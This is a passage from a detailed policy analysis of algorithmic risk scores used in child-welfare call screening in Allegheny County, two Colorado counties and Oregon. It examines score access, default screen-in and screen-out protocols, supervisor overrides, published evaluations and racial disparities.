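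Oregon DHS worried that screeners might gather less information because they were relying on the score, or feel pressure to follow it despite clear evidence to the contrary. It also worried that they might adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. The agency showed the score late so that it wouldn't influence screeners while they were still collecting facts. It also planned to track data entry for signs that screeners were leaving out or adding information.

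Douglas and Oregon both delayed showing the score, but until different points. Oregon wanted screeners to finish gathering the facts first, and was content for them to see the score before deciding. Douglas wanted the team to reach a decision before seeing it. A similar concern about bias led Oregon to use only four tiers, to discourage screeners from setting their own thresholds.

Only trained screeners could use Oregon's tool. From December 2018 to mid-February 2019 there were 11 of them, and they helped shape the policy and training for everyone else. By July 2019, about 90 percent of screeners had completed the training and were using the scores. The state was also merging its local hotlines into one, and about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff came from outside child welfare. Many of these screeners probably had little experience of their own to weigh against a score, which may have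 made the tool more influential than the agency's cautious wording suggests.

Neither Oregon document says whether supervisors could see the scores. Workgroups of field staff, supervisors, administrators and legal representatives advised the developers on access and permissions, but Oregon DHS does not report what they recommended for supervisors.

### Keeping the score from investigators

Douglas County debated at length whether investigators should know a referral's score. Those in favour worried that if a team screened in a referral because of a high score, the allegation itself might look innocuous, and the investigator might not understand why it was screened in. The team might have wanted to offer the family help before things got worse, and an investigator who checked only the allegation would miss that opportunity.

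The argument against sharing the score was that it could interfere with the investigator's clinical judgment. An investigator who expects danger may see it in an ambiguous situation. The county took what it considered the conservative course and withheld the score "at this stage". It also said it would try not to assign an investigation to a caseworker who had sat on the RED Team for the same referral, which was probably achievable on most days with about 30 front-line staff in the pool. Vaithianathan and colleagues do not explain how a team should tell an investigator why it had screened in a mild allegation, so the original problem remained.

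Withholding the score from investigators also makes the model's results easier to trust. The models predict removal, so if a high score made an investigator more likely to recommend removal, the score would help cause the outcome that later made the prediction look correct. Withholding it does not remove this problem entirely, because the score can still affect which families staff investigate.

Allegheny had a similar debate before launching the AFST and reached the same conclusion. Screeners learned in training not to mention scores when discussing a referral with a worker who might investigate it. The courts could not see the scores either. An investigator could still guess that a family had scored high if the allegation seemed unusually mild, which no access rule can prevent.

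By 2019, the county was reconsidering. It believed that investigators and their managers were still declining to offer services to too many high-risk families, or were not prioritizing them properly once their cases were open. It planned to explore several wider uses of the score:

- giving it to the manager who oversees investigations, to help set response times and staffing;
- giving it to the supervisors of investigators, so that they could check that staff had examined high-risk cases thoroughly;
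- using it to select cases for quality reviews;
- replacing the risk assessment that the state requires.

Five years later, the department reported that no investigator or other caseworker saw the score after the decision to investigate. That statement does not cover managers or quality reviewers, so it does not show whether the county adopted any of the other ideas.

Investigators in Larimer could not use the tool, but they could learn a score by reading the notes of the team's discussion, most of which contained the number, or by attending the meeting. Grimon and Mills acknowledge both possibilities. They heard of no investigator who had consulted a score for a visit, although a worker who had glanced at the notes might never have mentioned it. They also made a more persuasive check, comparing families whose scores had been available to the team with families whose scores had not. They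 found no marked difference in how investigators behaved, so any scores that investigators did learn do not seem to have had much effect.

### Access and timing in the four designs

The Allegheny column describes the tool since Version 2, and the Larimer column describes the trial.

| | Allegheny | Douglas | Larimer | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score during screening | Call screener and supervisor | RED Team, or a supervisor alone for Youth-in-Crisis referrals | The whole team | Trained screeners; supervisors' access not stated |
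| When they see it | After the screener's own risk and safety ratings, before the decision | After the team reaches a decision, before recording it; timing for Youth-in-Crisis supervisors not stated | After hearing the call narrative, before deliberating | After data entry, before the decision |
| What the display shows | Highest score on a coloured bar; if a protocol applies, the screener sees a message without the number (supervisor's view not stated) | Score from 1 to 20; other details not stated | Each child's score, with the highest most prominent, and the probability of removal | Two scores from 1 to 4 for each child, and the highest of each type |
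| Whether staff must look | Yes, they must generate a score before finalizing the decision | The procedure includes it; whether a team may skip it is not stated | No, but managers encourage it | Yes, they must affirm that they have reviewed the scores |
| Investigators | No access | No access; the county tries to keep RED Team members off the resulting investigations | No access to the tool, but team notes often include the score | Not stated |

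## Whether a high or low score binds the decision

Allegheny is the only one of the four agencies whose published rules set a default decision based on the score. Since August 2016, the default there has been to screen in referrals with a high enough score, and since late 2018, it has been to screen out those with a low enough score. A supervisor can override either default. Douglas and Larimer set no default decisions, and Oregon's published documents mention none. Douglas did plan to have managers check some of the decisions that went against the score.

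### Allegheny's "mandatory" screen-in

In their 2017 report on Version 1, the developers described a threshold above which call screeners "would be required" to accept a referral for an in-person investigation, though supervisors could override the requirement at their discretion. The threshold was based on the highest placement score among the children, regardless of age. The report doesn't specify the score, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services later said it was 18 or higher. In the developers' historical data, 24 percent of referrals reached the threshold.

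County leaders cared most about deaths and near-deaths from abuse, so the developers set the threshold to capture as many of those cases as possible. Of the 123 referrals that named a child with a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse, 60 (49 percent) fell into the mandatory group, about twice the group's share of all referrals. Some of the injuries came before the referral or prompted it, and only 18 referrals came more than 50 days before the injury, so the 49 percent is not the share of injuries that the threshold would have predicted. The developers treated these cases as a marker of high-risk families and did not claim that the threshold would have prevented them.

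About 22 percent of the mandatory group ended in placement within two years, compared with 2 percent of the low group. Staff working without the tool had investigated 75 percent of the mandatory group, so a rule with no exceptions would have added investigations for the remaining quarter, equal to about 6 percent of all referrals.

The AFST's "mandatory" label was inaccurate because it marked a default that a supervisor could override by closing the referral. The county documented and reviewed such overrides. Pennsylvania law, by contrast, does mandate an investigation of every CPS report.

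The county also gave staff conflicting signals. The screen displayed a mandatory screen-in, while trainers told staff that the tool didn't require any response and that they could still screen out high-scoring cases. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in its reply to an ethics review that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment about whether to investigate. By 2019 the department was putting "mandatory screen-in" in quotation marks because supervisors could refuse it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the tool's first years, more accurately describes the policy as guidelines meant to "strongly encourage" investigation of the highest-scoring cases.

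Under Version 1, staff investigated only 61 percent of the referrals labeled mandatory, so the label did not bind their decision, though it may still have discouraged some screeners from arguing for closure.

An older rule restricted staff more firmly than the score did. Before the AFST, staff could not close a GPS report involving a child aged six or under without a field screen, which is a visit to check on the child before deciding whether to open a full investigation. When the tool launched, the county narrowed this requirement to three situations:

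- the allegations affected a child aged three or under;
- the referral was the family's fourth in two years, with no earlier investigation;
- the children were in home or online schooling.

Screeners could also request a field screen whenever they wanted more information. None of this depended on the score, and the county mentions no override in its description of the rule. A two-year-old with a score of 2 was therefore more certain to get a visit than a ten-year-old with a score of 20.

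### The protocols that replaced it

Version 2 replaced the mandatory label with a high-risk protocol and added a low-risk protocol, which the county has since widened.

| | Version 1 (2016 to 2018) | Version 2, as of April 2019 | As of April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset to screen-in | Highest placement score of 18 or more | Highest score of 18 to 20, and at least one child under 16 | Highest score of 18 to 20, and at least one child under 16 |
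| Preset to screen-out | None | Highest score of 1 to 10, and every child 12 or older | Highest score of 1 to 12, and every child 7 or older |
| Who may override | Supervisor | Supervisor | Intake supervisor |
| What the county records | Overrides documented and reviewed | Written justification for closing a high-risk referral; requirement for low-risk overrides not stated | Not stated |

One of Allegheny County's 2019 documents extended the high-risk rule to 16-year-olds, but the FAQ its Department of Human Services published that year did not, and neither does the April 2024 wording.

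The high-risk protocol applies to a household with a score of 18 if at least one child is under 16, but the low-risk protocol applies only if every child is seven or older. A three-year-old in the home therefore rules out the low-risk default at any score but doesn't alone trigger the high-risk one. If the only children are 16 and 17, even a score of 20 sets no default. Staff have full discretion over all referrals outside the two protocols.

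The low-risk change affects many ordinary families. Suppose a household has children aged 8 and 11 and a highest score of 12. In 2019 the screener would have seen the 12, and the supervisor would have been free to decide whether to investigate. In 2024 the screener would have seen a message recommending screen-out, and a supervisor who wanted an investigation would have had to override it. The county does not say when it made this change, only that leadership has driven changes in its policies, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. In 2019 it was considering a "stronger approach" to bring decisions closer to the model at very high and very low scores, and the wider low-risk rule may have come out of that.

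The county calls its defaults "nudges", meaning arrangements that make one choice easier without forbidding the others. It says it adopted them because it worried that the score would have too much power. That makes sense if the alternative was a rule with no exceptions, but a default gives the score more power than simply showing the number would, because a supervisor has to write a reason to reject a high-risk default but not to accept it. The county has not described what counts as an adequate reason or whether anyone may reject the reason a supervisor gives.

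### Managers' review in Douglas and free choice in Larimer

Douglas has no equivalent of the protocols. But during the four-week trial before launch, the county drew up a plan for its intake manager and an administrator to share the job of reviewing high-scoring referrals that a RED Team wanted to screen out. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe this as a real-time practice, so the review could presumably change what happened to the family. The county also planned to look back periodically at low-scoring referrals that teams had screened in. The investigator would already have visited by then, so this review could only inform later decisions.

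The report does not define a high score or say whether the manager could reverse the team's decision. It describes both reviews as support for supervision and training, which suggests they are meant more for discussing decisions than for reversing them. The plan covers RED Team recommendations, so it may not apply to Youth-in-Crisis referrals, which a supervisor decides alone.

Douglas's review may constrain staff more than Allegheny's default in one respect. An Allegheny supervisor who disagrees with the high-risk protocol can write a justification and close the referral, whereas in Douglas managers outside the team also review the decision. If Douglas staff want to close a referral for a four-year-old with a score of 19, the team's supervisor has to approve the closure, a second supervisor has to review it because the child is under six, and the intake manager or administrator reviews it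 too.

The score was least binding in Larimer. Teams there did not even have to look at it, so they are unlikely to have had to justify departing from it. Grimon and Mills describe the score as a complement to human decisions, not a replacement, and they only simulate a mandatory threshold.

### Oregon's unanswered question about supervisors

In its November 2019 account of the tool, Oregon DHS said that it did not present the scores as "answers" or "directions" and that agencies should expect expert decision makers to sometimes override a model. In its mid-2019 research brief, *Safety at Screening*, the agency said screeners should combine the estimates with professional discretion and the information they had collected.

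Neither document requires a screener to consult a supervisor before going against a score. Oregon may still have had such a requirement, because an agency may put it in its screening procedures and leave it out of a description of the model. The Oregon Administrative Rules in force in March 2024 don't settle the question, because Oregon had already dropped the tool by then. They required that every report closed at screening be reviewed by a supervisor or designee within ten days of its arrival. If the same rule applied while the tool was in use, a supervisor or designee would have reviewed every closed report whatever its score.

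No screener in Oregon had to follow a score, but the agency expected the scores to affect the overall pattern of decisions. The brief lists changes that the agency expected by December 2019, including a lower rate of investigation for reports with scores of 1 or 2 and a higher rate for scores of 3 or 4. A binding rule would need to say how to classify a child who scores 1 for removal and 4 for a later investigation, but the brief doesn't explain this.

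### One referral under four sets of rules

In an invented referral, a neighbour calls to complain that two brothers, aged eight and ten, ride their bicycles in the street after dark. She has seen no injuries and has no other worries. But the family has a long record, including several referrals in the past year and a recent stay in foster care for the younger boy. In this example, the younger boy scores 19 in Allegheny and in both Colorado counties, and 4 for removal in Oregon.

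In Allegheny, the screener rates the family's risk and safety and then runs the AFST. The high-risk message appears, and the system presets the referral to screen-in. The screener can recommend closing it, but only the supervisor can override the default and must justify doing so in writing. If the supervisor does not, an investigator visits. Version 1 would have produced much the same result if the 19 came from the placement score.

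In Douglas, staff might close the referral before it reaches a RED Team if the complaint doesn't meet the conditions for an assessment. If it reaches a team, the members discuss it, probably decide to screen it out, and then see the score of 19. They can keep their decision, but the intake manager or the administrator should review it. The second supervisor's review does not apply because neither boy is under six.

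A Larimer team would hear the neighbour's complaint and then, most likely, the score, though it could skip the score. If the members agreed that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, they should close the referral, however long the family's record. An Oregon screener would see the score of 4, affirm having reviewed it and make a decision. According to the published account, the screener would not have to give any special justification.

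Staff in any of the four systems could close this referral, and they would probably be right to. If nobody objects to the score, Allegheny investigates the family by default, whereas the other three systems investigate only if someone decides to.

Allegheny's low-risk protocol creates the opposite problem, because it can make it easier to screen out a child who needs a visit. Suppose a teacher reports that a 13-year-old boy, an only child, says his father sometimes locks him out overnight. The family has a short record and a score of 4, and the county classes the report as GPS. The system presets the referral to screen-out, so no one will visit unless a supervisor overrides it. A good supervisor would, since a short record is little evidence of what happened last night, but a tired one might accept the default. The other three agencies' published rules don't preset such a referral to screen-out.

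### What a binding cutoff would have changed in Oregon

Oregon DHS calculated scores for 144,166 children in old reports and compared the scores with what staff had done and what happened over the next two years. The screeners had not seen these scores. The results for the removal model were as follows.

| Removal score | Share of children | Share whom staff investigated | Share who entered foster care | Entered care after an investigation | Entered care after staff closed the report |
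|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 61% | 47% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 21% | 55% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 67% | 55% | 62% | 40% |

The lowest tier contained 21,625 children, and staff investigated 7,353 of them. Oregon DHS reports that 216 children, or 1 percent of the tier, entered foster care. The agency seems to have calculated 216 from a rounded percentage, because the separate rates in the last two columns imply about 130. By either figure, most of the children investigated in this tier stayed at home.

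The top tier included about 4,300 children. Staff closed a third of the reports in this tier, which involved about 1,400 children. About 570 of those children, or 40 percent, entered foster care within two years.

If Oregon had required staff to investigate every child who scored 4 and none who scored 1, the first rule would have added investigations for about 1,400 children and the second would have prevented them for about 7,350. Overall, Oregon would have investigated about 5,900 fewer children, a drop of around 9 percent. Screeners would have kept their discretion over the 82 percent of children who scored 2 or 3, including roughly three quarters of those who later entered care.

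These figures are rough, partly because the table counts children while staff screen whole reports. Oregon gives each report the highest score of any child in it, so a child with a 1 whose sister has a 3 belongs to a report scored 3. Fewer children would therefore have avoided an investigation than the calculation suggests. A 4 for one child would also have brought siblings with lower scores into an investigation.

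The table shows that the 570 children entered foster care after staff closed a report, but it does not show why, so it cannot establish that a binding rule would have saved them. In some cases an earlier visit might have found a danger that nobody saw until later. In others, the crisis may have begun a year after the call, and an investigator would have found nothing. An early investigation might have brought help that kept the family together, or it might have led to the same removal sooner. Even a change in the number of removals would not show whether children were safer, because removals depend on the agency's decisions as well as on the danger to children.

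The screeners' choices further complicate the comparison. Among children who scored a 4, 62 percent of those investigated entered care, compared with 40 percent of those whose reports were closed. Screeners may have used details the model lacked to pick out the more dangerous reports, and the investigations themselves may have led to some of the removals. Both probably happened, but the table doesn't separate their effects.

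The same caution applies to the lowest tier. About 70 of the children with a score of 1 entered care after staff investigated. Closing every report with that score without an investigation might have left some of these children in serious danger and spared others an unnecessary removal. The low removal rate also doesn't prove that the other visits were useless, because some may have connected families with help. State law might also have required some of those investigations whatever the score.

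A similar question arises with Oregon's other score, which predicts a later investigation. Among children who scored 4 and whose reports staff closed without an investigation, 75 percent were the subject of one within two years. Investigating the first report might have made the later investigation unnecessary, or the family might have been investigated twice. To find out what a binding rule achieves, an agency would have to apply it to some reports and not to similar ones, then compare the two groups using measures of harm that do not depend on the agency's own decisions.

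### Human judgement and the choice of threshold

Before launching the AFST, Allegheny commissioned an ethics review from the academics Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. They thought the county should compare the tool with staff's existing decisions, which also produced errors and racial disparities. They considered predictive models more accurate than even very good professionals relying on experience, and they found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available.

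The reviewers still wanted experienced professionals to exercise judgement, but they were content for much of it to come after the screening decision. They noted that the county might respond to high scores with mandatory home visits, which they saw as a chance for a professional to judge the family's real situation. On this view, a binding screen-in is compatible with human judgement because the investigator can still conclude that nothing is wrong. The county went further than the reviewers had asked and also kept discretion at the screening stage.

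Dare and Gambrill's argument depends on the visit being helpful, or at least fairly harmless. They recommended that it be supportive and as unintrusive as possible, and they distinguished it from a police stop prompted by biased arrest data. Many families might not see the difference. In seven discussion groups that the county summarized in 2024, parents, lawyers and social workers worried that predictive tools widened surveillance and reinforced the agencies' punitive role. Because an investigation can end with a child being taken from the family, good intentions are not enough to justify a threshold that leads to more investigations.

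In a 2023 conference paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, Marissa Gerchick and eight colleagues examined the values built into the AFST. The thresholds clearly reflect such values, since no calculation can establish that 18 is the right score at which to preset an investigation. A lower cutoff would find more children in danger but also send investigators to more families who don't need them, and someone has to decide how many needless visits are acceptable for each child found. In Version 1, the county's concern with deaths and near-deaths guided that decision. The choice also had racial consequences, since Black children made up 51 percent of the mandatory group in the developers' data and 37 percent of all children in the data.

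Allegheny's score ranks referrals in twenty groups. If maltreatment fell by half and the developers rebuilt the scale on the new referrals, a cutoff of 18 would still select the top three groups. The cutoff therefore sets the share of families the county investigates by default more directly than it sets the level of danger that justifies an investigation.

In April 2024 the county restated its general defence that staff made worse decisions without the tool and still have discretion with it. Before the AFST, it reports, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That is a reasonable argument for giving staff a score, but it does not explain why the low-risk default should extend to a score of 12 instead of 10, or to children of seven instead of twelve. The appeal to discretion is weaker still, because the county judged the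 defaults partly by how much they increased agreement with the model. It can't expect the defaults to influence supervisors and also treat them as harmless because supervisors may refuse.

Dare and Gambrill's reasoning is hardest to apply to the low-risk protocol, which the county added more than two years after launch. They accepted errors in high scores partly because an investigator would visit and could correct them. When the protocol closes a referral by default, nobody visits, and the county may not learn of a mistake until someone calls again.

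## How Allegheny staff have used their power to override

Between December 2016 and November 2018, Allegheny staff closed 39 percent of the referrals that Version 1 of the AFST had labeled "mandatory" and preset to screen-in, and investigated the other 61 percent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the investigation rates for this group and the other risk levels in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

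| Risk level | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |
| All | 41% |

Staff investigated the mandatory group about twice as often as the low group, so their decisions loosely followed the score. The investigation rate rose most between the high and mandatory groups. The default may have caused that increase, or staff may have recognized that these families were at greater risk. Version 1 set no default for low scores, so staff were not overriding the tool when they investigated 31 percent of the low group.

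In the developers' older data, staff working without a score investigated 75 percent of the group that would have received the mandatory label. The drop to 61 percent doesn't show that the tool made staff more reluctant to investigate, because the older data included CPS reports, which staff had to investigate, and the overall investigation rate was already falling before staff began using the tool.

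*A Case Study of Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making* (2018), by Alexandra Chouldechova, Rhema Vaithianathan and two colleagues, examined the tool's early use. It found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' April 2024 research summary. The county doesn't explain why this is lower than its own figure of 39 percent.

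The 2024 summary says only that supervisors "regularly" override the defaults in the protocols that replaced the label in late 2018. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that closing a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while investigating a low-risk one does not. The low-risk default is therefore easier to reject than the county's reference to supervisors suggests. It also applied to only about 4 percent of referrals until the county widened it in October 2019.

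### The reasons screeners gave

The county hired Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, to study how staff responded to the tool. The firm's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports that 16 of the 21 call screeners answered a survey two months after launch, and 18 answered another in early 2017. With so few respondents, one changed answer moves a percentage by about six points.

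Half of the screeners in the later survey were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Seventy-two percent said a score occasionally seemed wrong, and another 11 percent said this happened more often. Screeners mainly complained that the tool could not account for a family's present circumstances. It might give a high score to parents already receiving services and doing better. One screener wrote that the score "frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". Others pointed to records they knew were out of date.

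Some of the disagreement was over what "risk" meant. The model predicted removal or another referral over the next two years, but screeners were used to thinking of risk as an imminent threat of serious harm. A screener could accept that a family would probably come back to the agency's attention and still see no reason to visit this week.

Three screeners who did not use the score said they had already formed a recommendation before running it. The county's procedure encouraged this, since screeners had to rate risk and safety first. The system locked those ratings once the score appeared, and one screener asked the county to leave them open so that staff could adjust their recommendations. According to the county's summary, Chouldechova and colleagues found that decisions matched the screeners' own ratings more closely than they matched the AFST score.

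When a score looked wrong, half of the 18 screeners said they told a supervisor. Three went back to the records.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues later observed and interviewed screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the department's 2024 summary, the screeners used the details of an allegation to form a view of what was causing the family's problems, then decided whether to rely on the score. They did not know which facts went into the score or how much each counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what would change.

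In the 2017 survey, by contrast, 89 percent of respondents had said they understood the content of the data sources behind the score. The staff and the tool had changed by the time of the interviews, but people also tend to overrate their understanding until someone asks them to explain.

Some screeners in Kawakami's study felt pressure to follow the tool, or didn't want to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. If screeners in 2017 and 2018 felt the same way, the 39 percent override rate probably understates how often they thought a mandatory screen-in was wrong.

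### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault during the tool's first year made it possible to partly test whether staff rejected the right recommendations, which an override rate alone does not show. Live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so the model sometimes calculated scores as if a family's record did not exist. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct, but some errors moved a referral across the threshold for a mandatory screen-in.

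Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by recalculating the scores from the full records and comparing them with the scores staff had seen. They also compared decisions after the launch with those from January 2015 to July 2016, before staff had any score.

The study tested for automation bias, where people follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, where people disregard a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Allegheny's staff did not fit either description well. Their decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, so they were using the tool. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

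The order of work probably helped staff notice the error, because screeners searched the family's records before seeing the score and may have seen the ones that the tool had counted as zero. Staff would have had less chance of noticing it if the county had shown the score first or cut back the search to save time. The protocol messages introduced later may make errors harder to notice, because screeners no longer see a number that looks too high or too low.

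This is good evidence that staff could compensate for missing data, but weaker evidence that they could recognize when a correctly calculated score was misleading, because the study's "correct" score was still the model's estimate. A family with a long record can be safe today, and recalculating the score would not reveal that. Individual screeners also may not have realized that the tool had malfunctioned. They may have given weight to what they had read in the records.

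### The two Stanford evaluations

The county also wanted to know whether screening had improved overall. It decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, and hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to compare decisions before and after the launch. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compares about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. All were on GPS referrals, which staff could choose to screen in or out.

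The analysis leaves out the first four months of the tool's use, when the county generated a score only if a child on the referral already had a county record. Newborns usually had no record, even if their parents' records contained many warnings.

The evaluators considered a decision to investigate accurate if the agency then took further action or if somebody referred the child again within two months. They considered a closure accurate if nobody referred the child again in that time. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not directly influence their choice to take further action. Repeat referrals are a poorer measure, since people may keep calling about a safe child or never call about one in danger.

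By these measures, decisions to investigate became more accurate after the launch, though part of the improvement faded. It faded faster for Black children, for whom there was no significant overall gain in accuracy. Closures became slightly less accurate, mostly among children aged four to six. The county had stopped requiring field screens for that age group when it introduced the tool, so the loss of those visits is a more likely cause than the score. The launch also largely halted the earlier decline in the share of children whom staff investigated.

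The evaluators had expected screeners to become more consistent with one another, since everyone would see the same score for the same referral. They found no significant change among the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period, but with so few screeners they could have detected only a large change.

The county department explained the lack of change by saying that staff often disagreed with the tool and that the county had given screeners more autonomy when it launched the AFST. Before the launch, screeners gathered information and supervisors made the decision. Afterward, screeners made a recommendation, which a supervisor approved or changed. Because the county introduced the score and the default at the same time as it gave screeners a larger part in the decision, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

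Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied the later LASSO model in the second phase of their work, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). They compared about 20,000 children referred between late October 2019 and March 2021 with the same group from before the tool. The probability of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and most of the increase came from children under the high-risk protocol. This is indirect evidence that the default, the score or both had some influence on supervisors, but it doesn't show how many defaults they rejected.

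The evaluation also found that the agency became 8 percentage points less likely to accept investigated children for services, even though these children now had higher scores on average. If the tool had been directing investigators to families in greater need, acceptance should have risen. But acceptance also fell for CPS reports, where the score played no part in screening, so something else was lowering it, such as the policy changes of those years or the COVID-19 pandemic.

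The results for the next six months were more encouraging. New referrals fell by 1.2 points among children whom staff had investigated and by 1.4 points among those whose referrals they had closed. Removals from home after a GPS investigation fell by 2.7 points, and those after a CPS investigation fell by 1.5 points. Fewer than 1 percent of the children whose referrals staff had closed entered care within six months. These figures give no sign that closures had become more dangerous. But the pandemic makes them hard to trust, because children out of school have less contact with teachers who might report a concern.

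Rittenhouse and colleagues found the opposite change. In their data from 2010 to 2020, the share of investigated GPS referrals that led to an open case rose by 8.8 percentage points after the county introduced the AFST. In its 2024 summary, the county reasonably describes the evidence on case openings as inconclusive. The direction of the change seems to depend on which years a study compares.

Neither Stanford evaluation compared the high-scoring referrals that supervisors closed with similar ones that they sent for investigation. The evaluations can therefore describe how the whole system performed, but not whether the overrides helped or harmed children. In 2019 the department said it would look into cases in which staff had closed a high-scoring referral for a child aged four to six, then investigated after another call.

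### Staff, the score and the racial gap

Researchers disagree most openly about whether staff or the tool reduced racial disparities. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues credited the staff in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They compared the decisions staff made using the AFST with those that would have followed from the score alone.

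In April 2022, after the researchers had written their paper, the county told them that it used different data for its own analysis and that an identification number in their data could cover more than one child. It also sent them a new dataset and recommended different rules for excluding referrals. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation from the paper. The table uses the revised figures for GPS referrals, and its last row applies a stricter cutoff to the researchers' counts.

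| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, investigating the high and mandatory groups | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, investigating only the mandatory group | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The researchers concluded that staff had reduced the algorithm's disparity by 10.8 points, from 17.9 to 7.1. This main finding doesn't depend on where they put the cutoff for their imaginary rule. The rule would have investigated far more children than staff did, but a rule that investigated only the mandatory group would have reached far fewer, and its gap would still have been wider than the staff's.

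Staff could have narrowed the racial gap without setting out to correct the score for race. If they had ignored race and applied the county's average investigation rate for each risk level (61 percent of the mandatory group, 47 percent of the high group, and so on), they would have investigated about 49 percent of Black children and 45 percent of white children, given the mix of risk levels in the revised data. That gap of 4 points is smaller because a child's score matters less to the decision when staff follow it loosely. The actual gap was 7 points, so staff apparently still investigated Black children somewhat more often than white children at the same risk level. This calculation is rough because the rates and the risk levels cover slightly different periods.

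The re-run also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the score alone made the right decision for 51.0 percent of children and staff did so for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the score was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate, and they object to the test because screeners are not trying to predict the events the model predicts. The original data also showed investigations rising by about 10 points after the launch, but the revised data showed no noticeable change. Any single rate from Allegheny, including the 61 percent, may depend heavily on which referrals the analyst leaves out.

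Rittenhouse and colleagues instead studied whether the gap between Black and white families had narrowed after the county adopted the tool. Rittenhouse's two co-authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract and were still working with the county on other projects. They disclose this and state that nobody commissioned the study. Chouldechova, who co-wrote the erroneous-score study, had also published with Vaithianathan. Stapleton, Cheng and their colleagues worked at universities and do not appear among the tool's developers.

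The study used difference-in-differences on about 91,000 GPS referrals to measure how much the racial gap in investigation rates changed after the AFST launched. This method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Before the launch, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals involving Black children than for those involving only white children. The gap then narrowed by 2.0 points, or 19 percent. Among referrals with the same score and similar recorded characteristics, the initial gap was 5.9 points, and it narrowed by 2.7 points, or 46 percent.

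The largest change was at scores of 19 and 20, where the racial gap fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Much of this drop seems to have come from staff investigating more of the high-scoring white families, which can narrow the gap even if no Black family is spared an investigation. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the additional investigations helped, and the researchers make no claim about that.

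They also studied outcomes after staff screened a referral in, using CPS reports as a comparison group. The racial gap in case openings fell by 5.6 points, almost all of the original gap, and the gap in removals within three months fell by 3.1 points, roughly three-quarters of the original. For removals, the change came from investigated Black families, whose removal rate fell by 1.9 points. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Staff using the tool may have found Black children in danger early enough for services to keep them at home. Or the tool may have marked some Black families as high-risk although removal was unlikely in the near term, so staff investigated referrals they would once have closed.

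If the second explanation is right, some of the closures that the high-risk protocol discouraged had been sound. The study cannot show whether that explanation is right. It also cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of the new role for screeners and the narrower field-screen rule, which were introduced at the same time and could have affected Black and white families differently.

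Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the AFST to make decisions without people. They are right, and this limits what the comparison can show about the tool's actual effect. The comparison is still useful for judging a proposal to make the defaults harder to override, since each step toward that would bring decisions closer to those the score alone would produce.

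The two results are compatible, because a score that would produce a wide gap if it made every decision can still help staff narrow the gap in their own decisions. In Stapleton and colleagues' revised figures, the gap in staff decisions also narrowed after the launch, by 0.7 points, but they did not adjust that figure for other changes, and it is too small to support much of a claim. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no significant change in disparities. On this evidence, the AFST probably did not widen the racial gap in investigations and may have narrowed it modestly.

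### The county's reading of the research

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services is more confident, stating in a heading of its 2024 summary that the AFST "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". As evidence, it cites Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, the second Stanford evaluation and the Colorado trial, in which Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children.

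The summary gives the stronger version of several results. It reports Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that the gap in investigations fell by 46 percent among similar referrals, but omits their finding that the overall gap fell by 19 percent. It also reports that the gaps in investigations, acceptance for services and removals narrowed by 32, 92 and 100 percent in the second Stanford evaluation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves wrote that some racial differences in the six-month outcomes had narrowed and others had widened, and that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the accompanying policy changes.

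The county lists Cheng and colleagues' paper in its references but does not discuss their comparison. Its account of the erroneous-score study is sound, except that it omits the finding of no significant effect on disparities. The county also acknowledges that screeners distrusted the tool and knew little about how it worked.

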